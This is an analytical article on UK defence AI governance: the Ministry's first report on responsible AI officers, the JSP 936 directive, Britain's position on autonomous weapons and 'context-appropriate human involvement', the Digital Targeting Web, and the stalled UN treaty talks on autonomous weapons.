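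The Ministry published *Laying the Groundwork*, its report on the first round of annual statements, on 3 October 2025. The report lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, one fewer than officials had reported a year earlier. The Ministry did not explain the difference, which may only reflect a change in how it counted. The organisations include the three armed services, the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters and the UK Hydrographic Office, which makes nautical charts.

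More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Most mentioned AI in their strategies, though a minority were not yet using AI. Some had added the requirements of JSP 936 to their existing checks, and a few had set up AI centres. The report also recommended placing "Responsible AI Officers" inside units, which had worked in early trials. These officers are junior to the RAISO, to whom they can take problems, and they also pass on guidance and report incidents.

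Every statement identified a need for more suitably qualified and experienced staff, which the Ministry called the most significant challenge. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs, and the statements argued for dedicated teams, especially in larger organisations. Moore-Bick had warned the panel in May 2024 that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets would have to cover training and technical assurance.

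The shortage affects buying too. Organisations asked for more consistent contract terms, and the Ministry saw a risk of duplicated work where buyers lacked the expertise to judge what suppliers offered. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the related criticism that recent reforms had sped up British defence procurement without necessarily dealing with what is unusual about AI.

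The report's favourable findings are harder to assess. The Ministry concluded that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity" and that local management of ethical risk, though varied, was appropriate. Both conclusions rest on the organisations' statements about themselves, which the Ministry did not publish. It also did not give results for each organisation or describe any independent audit of the evidence. Readers cannot tell whether the Army is among those with ethics training, or how many projects went to the Second Permanent Secretary. In the summary, the Ministry promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them, so outsiders cannot check whether the DAU and the DAIC have carried them out.

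The admissions deserve more weight than the praise, because an organisation has little to gain from inventing a staff shortage. They are also supported by *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with government and industry across defence, national security and policing. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses technology in general, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". Several thought outside testers were essential because the Ministry lacked the skills and resources to do all the work. One said that colleagues saw assurance as standing still to think about a problem, and valued it less than rushing to deliver. The sample is small and only some of it concerned defence, but the interviews took place between August and October 2025, around the time the Ministry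 published its more positive account.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US federal government for Congress, published a review of responsible AI in the Department of Defense. The review, *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 378 reported uses of AI as of February 2026 and found workforce problems in the US department as well. It also made specific recommendations, so Congress can later ask whether the department followed them. The British report had neither a count of AI uses nor a list of recommendations.

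### What has changed since

The Ministry does not appear to have published a second RAISO report by December 2026, although the statements are annual. It had also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the next review was due by November 2026, but no revised edition seems to have appeared. Pollard was still citing the directive in January 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). Under the directive, the most serious cases and the annual statements go to the Second Permanent Secretary, whose role in AI policy since the 2025 reorganisation is unclear.

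Meanwhile, staff are using AI more widely. In the June 2026 memo, the Ministry of Defence's leaders urged everyone in the department to use it and promised better tools. In November, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the Ministry also leaves individual staff to verify AI output. This may be consistent with JSP 936, which makes users of low-risk office tools responsible for checking the output. For AI within its scope, though, the directive requires a clear label on any document that AI helped to produce. A policy paper on targeting is not obviously low-risk, even if its author used an ordinary office tool.

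The leaders also promised in June to develop the Ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, and to explore with the government's AI Security Institute ways to quickly evaluate any model from any supplier. Faster tests could relieve some of the pressure on scarce specialists, but the Army would still need someone who could judge whether a model's test results were good enough for a particular mission.

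## The position on autonomous weapons

Organisations that follow JSP 936 may develop most kinds of military AI if they manage the risks. Weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, usually called autonomous weapons, must meet a further condition, which the Ministry set out in the 2022 policy statement and its Annex C. States disagree on the exact definition of autonomous weapons.

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

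The Ministry of Defence wrote that human involvement could mean a person supervising the weapon in real time, or people setting limits in advance, which might cover where the weapon operates, for how long and what it may attack. A weapon can therefore meet the condition even if nobody is watching when it fires. By "fully autonomous" weapons, the Ministry seems to mean only those that fire by themselves without enough human involvement, including involvement beforehand, though many readers would take its statement to cover any weapon that fires by itself.

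"Meaningful human control" is a more common phrase in international debates than "context-appropriate involvement". *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) describes meaningful human control as the aim and context-appropriate involvement as the way people exercise it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to preserve meaningful human control, but through new binding rules. Britain and the ICRC can therefore use the same phrase and still disagree about whether a particular weapon is acceptable.

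### International humanitarian law and weapons reviews

The Ministry bases its position on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The law's principle of distinction requires forces to attack only military targets, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids suffering beyond that. Proportionality is probably the hardest principle to leave to a machine, because it depends on the surroundings as well as the target. For example, attacking an enemy ammunition lorry may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a school.

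Lawyers also examine each new weapon before the forces use it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Goldie (2022), then a defence minister, explained in a written answer, *Autonomous Weapons*, that serving military lawyers at the Ministry's doctrine centre carry out the British reviews. Their findings inform the instructions for using the weapon. If the lawyers find a weapon lawful on the open sea but not in a city, for example, the instructions can restrict its use to the open sea.

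These reviews cannot settle whether each later attack is lawful. They are also harder to carry out for a weapon that keeps learning in service, because it may come to behave differently from the version the lawyers examined. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons asked the government to set thresholds for when a weapon needs a new review. The government gave no threshold in its reply, but said it would review a weapon again if an update materially changed it and accepted that its review process had to adapt to learning systems.

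### How the argument works

The Ministry and the government have made their case in several documents, and it comes down to five claims:

1. Only people can be responsible for an attack, so a weapon without meaningful human involvement is unacceptable.
2. People exercise judgement over a weapon throughout its life, including when they design it, test it, train its operators, plan a mission and investigate what happened.
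3. Control can therefore come before the weapon fires, and limits set in advance can be enough.
4. The right kind of control depends on the weapon and the setting, so no single minimum suits every case.
5. Existing law already forbids weapons and uses that fail these tests, so Britain does not need a new ban.

The Lords committee and the government agreed about responsibility. The Ministry is also right that people influence a weapon throughout its life, but this does not show that any of them controls a particular attack. An engineer who chose the training data two years ago influenced how the weapon behaves, but could not have known that an ambulance would park next to today's target. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether limits set in advance can provide control over a particular attack.

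### A ship under missile attack

The Ministry gives the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.7 kilometres per second. If the ship's radar first detected one 50 kilometres away, the crew would have about 30 seconds. In that time someone would have to notice the alert, understand it and decide what to do, and the defensive weapon would still need time to reach the missile. If several missiles were coming, the ship could be sunk while waiting for an officer to approve each shot.

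The captain could instead switch on an automatic system when an attack seems likely. It may fire only at objects that fly like missiles, are heading for the ship and come within a set distance. The captain can switch it off when the danger has passed. The captain has judged in advance that anything behaving this way in this place is almost certainly an incoming weapon, and does not approve shots individually.

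According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, navies and armies have used automatic air defences for more than 20 years. By one estimate, 89 countries had them. Britain has Phalanx, which defends against incoming missiles and aircraft.

But the example is about as favourable as it could be, because the targets are machines, very few civilian objects resemble them, and the system runs for a short time around one ship. A drone might instead search a town for six hours with orders to attack any military vehicle inside a marked area. An officer would have set limits here too, but could not know who would be standing next to a vehicle in the fifth hour, and so could not judge in advance whether attacking it would be proportionate.

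Limits set in advance can amount to control if the person who sets them can foresee the situations in which the weapon will fire. The UK Government partly accepted this in 2024, when it wrote that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. It has not published how much a commander must be able to foresee, which people would need to know in cases like a drone over a town.

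### Software that proposes targets

The Ministry's condition applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so it does not cover software that only suggests them. In practice, a person approving each suggested target could exercise less judgement than the captain who decides to switch on the air defences, even though that approval seems to satisfy any demand for human control.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, quotes a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If ten people were always on duty to check them, each would have less than five minutes per target. That may be enough to check a tank in an open field, but it is little time to find out whether a building is still a barracks.

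The American strike on the school in Minab shows the danger of rushing human approval. Drone Wars UK, drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reported that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. They matched sites to the target library in days, a job that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. People had approved the targets, but had much less time to notice that one was out of date.

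Software could also make attacks more careful. Tollast and colleagues point out that it can use far more data about each target than a person could, which might make it easier to confirm what a target is and to estimate the harm to civilians. They add that little public data exists on whether the checks in recent digital targeting were good enough. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions would "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. The evidence does not support "inevitably", but people with less time to check a target have to rely more on the software.

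Speed also changes which humans are involved. British ministers and senior officers are used to following sensitive strikes closely. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, Tollast and colleagues expect most strike decisions to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. Under JSP 936, a risky AI system may need ministers' approval, but that approval comes long before a captain or major has to decide whether to act on one of the system's suggestions.

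### The Digital Targeting Web

These questions will become more pressing with the Digital Targeting Web, the Ministry's programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons through shared data and AI. The Ministry announced it in May 2025, and the government committed more than £1 billion to it. A basic version was due in 2026 and the full one in 2027, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. The Army is also buying related software, and Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* describes contracts with 26 companies to develop AI that supports targeting decisions.

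Officially, people remain the "deciders". In a hypothetical example from POST, a ship detects drones approaching a British base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat before ordering a jet to shoot them down. In another, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. A commander learns of the tank early, but the example ends before anyone decides to fire.

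Tollast and colleagues quote a strategic principle from the programme's slides for an industry event in March 2026: "automation by default, human by exception". This fits poorly with the 2022 policy statement, in which the Ministry's default was for people and machines to work as a team. On a generous reading, the principle means that computers should do routine work, such as moving data between systems, so that people can concentrate on difficult decisions. But a supplier who read only the slides could reasonably conclude that the Ministry wanted as few human checks as possible.

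Another principle on the slides was that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues thought this fundamentally misunderstood safeguards, which slow a process down by adding steps. An automated check against a list of protected sites is faster than a manual one but slower than no check, and sometimes its purpose is to stop an attack. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which all sell to armed forces, supported the research, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as a campaigner's.

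Some practitioners told the researchers they doubted that such rigorous safeguards were necessary. They argued that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules, so slowing down puts British forces at risk. Policy officials said they wanted to increase speed and capacity while maintaining quality. This aim is sensible, but it leaves open whether a commander should give up speed or quality when time is too short to have both.

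Some reports say the forces want to go further. Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* described military officials as openly discussing situations that would require fully autonomous weapons. Gadget Review is a consumer technology site, so its report is weak evidence about defence policy, and officials can discuss such situations without approving a weapon for them. But the forces might not need a new policy for some strikes of this kind. If limits set in advance count as human involvement, a weapon could attack without human intervention at the time and still comply with the 2022 rule.

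### The Lords committee asks for a definition

In December 2023 the House of Lords committee objected that Britain could not make good policy on autonomous weapons without defining them. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would make only some of those decisions itself.

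The UK Government refused to adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons, mainly because campaigners and other states tended to treat definitions as the starting point for a ban. It thought a ban would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A ban using that wording might cover a weapon that its operators never allowed to act autonomously.

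The objection to the wording is fair, but the government could have met it by defining autonomous *use*, so that the same weapon could count as autonomous in one setting and not in another. The diplomatic reason is weaker. A definition might be inconvenient in negotiations, but without one nobody can check Britain's statement that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them. The committee's definition might have covered the ship's automatic air defences when they fired at a crewed aircraft. Britain would then have had to admit that it already had a fully autonomous weapon, or explain why this one was acceptable.

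The government agreed with the committee that people need proper training before they operate or command autonomous weapons, though it thought they would not need an engineer's knowledge of the weapons. It also agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

### Is the test too vague?

Drone Wars UK called the requirement for context-appropriate human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and thought it impossible to know how it would work in practice. Three months after the Ministry published the requirement, Goldie told Parliament that officials and military staff were still working on the concept.

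The government responds that the range of military AI is too wide for one rule. In 2024 it listed some relevant circumstances, including a system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks in how it might behave. It also described controls before, during and after use, including testing, operator training and reports on what a weapon did. Drone Wars UK therefore overstates its case, because the policy would forbid a weapon that chose its own targets with no effective human limits, and it gives officials reasons to treat use in a city differently from use on the open sea.

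Still, the charge is partly right. A commander who wanted to send the drone over the town could quote the policy and point to limits on area, time and type of target, while a lawyer could quote the same policy to argue that those limits were too loose. Publishing a few examples of weapons that the Ministry would reject, with its reasons, would help a good deal and reveal little to an enemy.

### A treaty or existing law

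Many governments want an international treaty to settle such cases. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The Lords committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts towards an international agreement banning weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

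The UK prefers to develop norms, meaning shared expectations about responsible use, under existing law. The UK Government argued that humanitarian law already covers every weapon, whatever technology it uses, and that using a weapon in breach of that law is already illegal. It also worried that adversaries would press for a treaty to hold the UK back while ignoring it themselves.

This argument has some merit, since a treaty that named particular technologies could soon be out of date. But the worry about adversaries also applies to humanitarian law, and Britain does not think it should stop obeying that law. Agreeing that the law applies also does not settle how much human judgement it requires. The government has in effect conceded that more guidance would help. Britain proposed that the UN talks produce an authoritative statement of how the law applies to these weapons, and in March 2023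 it co-sponsored draft articles on weapons that by their nature cannot comply with the law. Türk's proposal would go further by forbidding some weapons that a careful commander might be able to use lawfully.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. Since 2024, a group of government experts has worked on a draft text under a Dutch chair. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had done so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

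When the convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from starting treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

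Most states supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states at the conference that backed a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. It told Edwards that 130 states supported one overall and only about a dozen opposed it. The figure of 98 is probably lower because it reflects only what states said in Geneva, not their earlier statements.

The outcome fits the position the government took in 2024, because it keeps the work in the forum Britain prefers and does not commit anyone to a treaty. Britain was not among the seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, that led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist did not describe Britain's stance, so its coverage does not show whether Britain argued for the outcome.

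### What comes from the DAU

Public evidence links the DAU only loosely to this position. The unit probably helped draft Annex C, given its supporting role in 2022, but the annex has no named author, and the ethics panel had no part in it. The Ministry does not appear to have credited the unit with the test of context-appropriate human involvement or with the idea that limits set in advance can satisfy that test.

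Other parts of government are responsible for most of the rest. The Defence Secretary presented the 2024 response to Parliament on behalf of the government, and the Foreign Office normally handles negotiations at the UN. The military lawyers who review new weapons work at the doctrine centre. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the National Armaments Director's group lead the Digital Targeting Web, according to POST.

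The DAU's clearest influence is through JSP 936, which applies to AI in weapons and targeting software. But Tollast and colleagues found that British targeting policy still rests on older documents, including the Ministry's own targeting directive and NATO doctrine. One senior policymaker told them the policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The researchers thought it too early to be sure that the existing policy was sufficient, because the Ministry had not yet settled what targeting would look like once the new system was complete.
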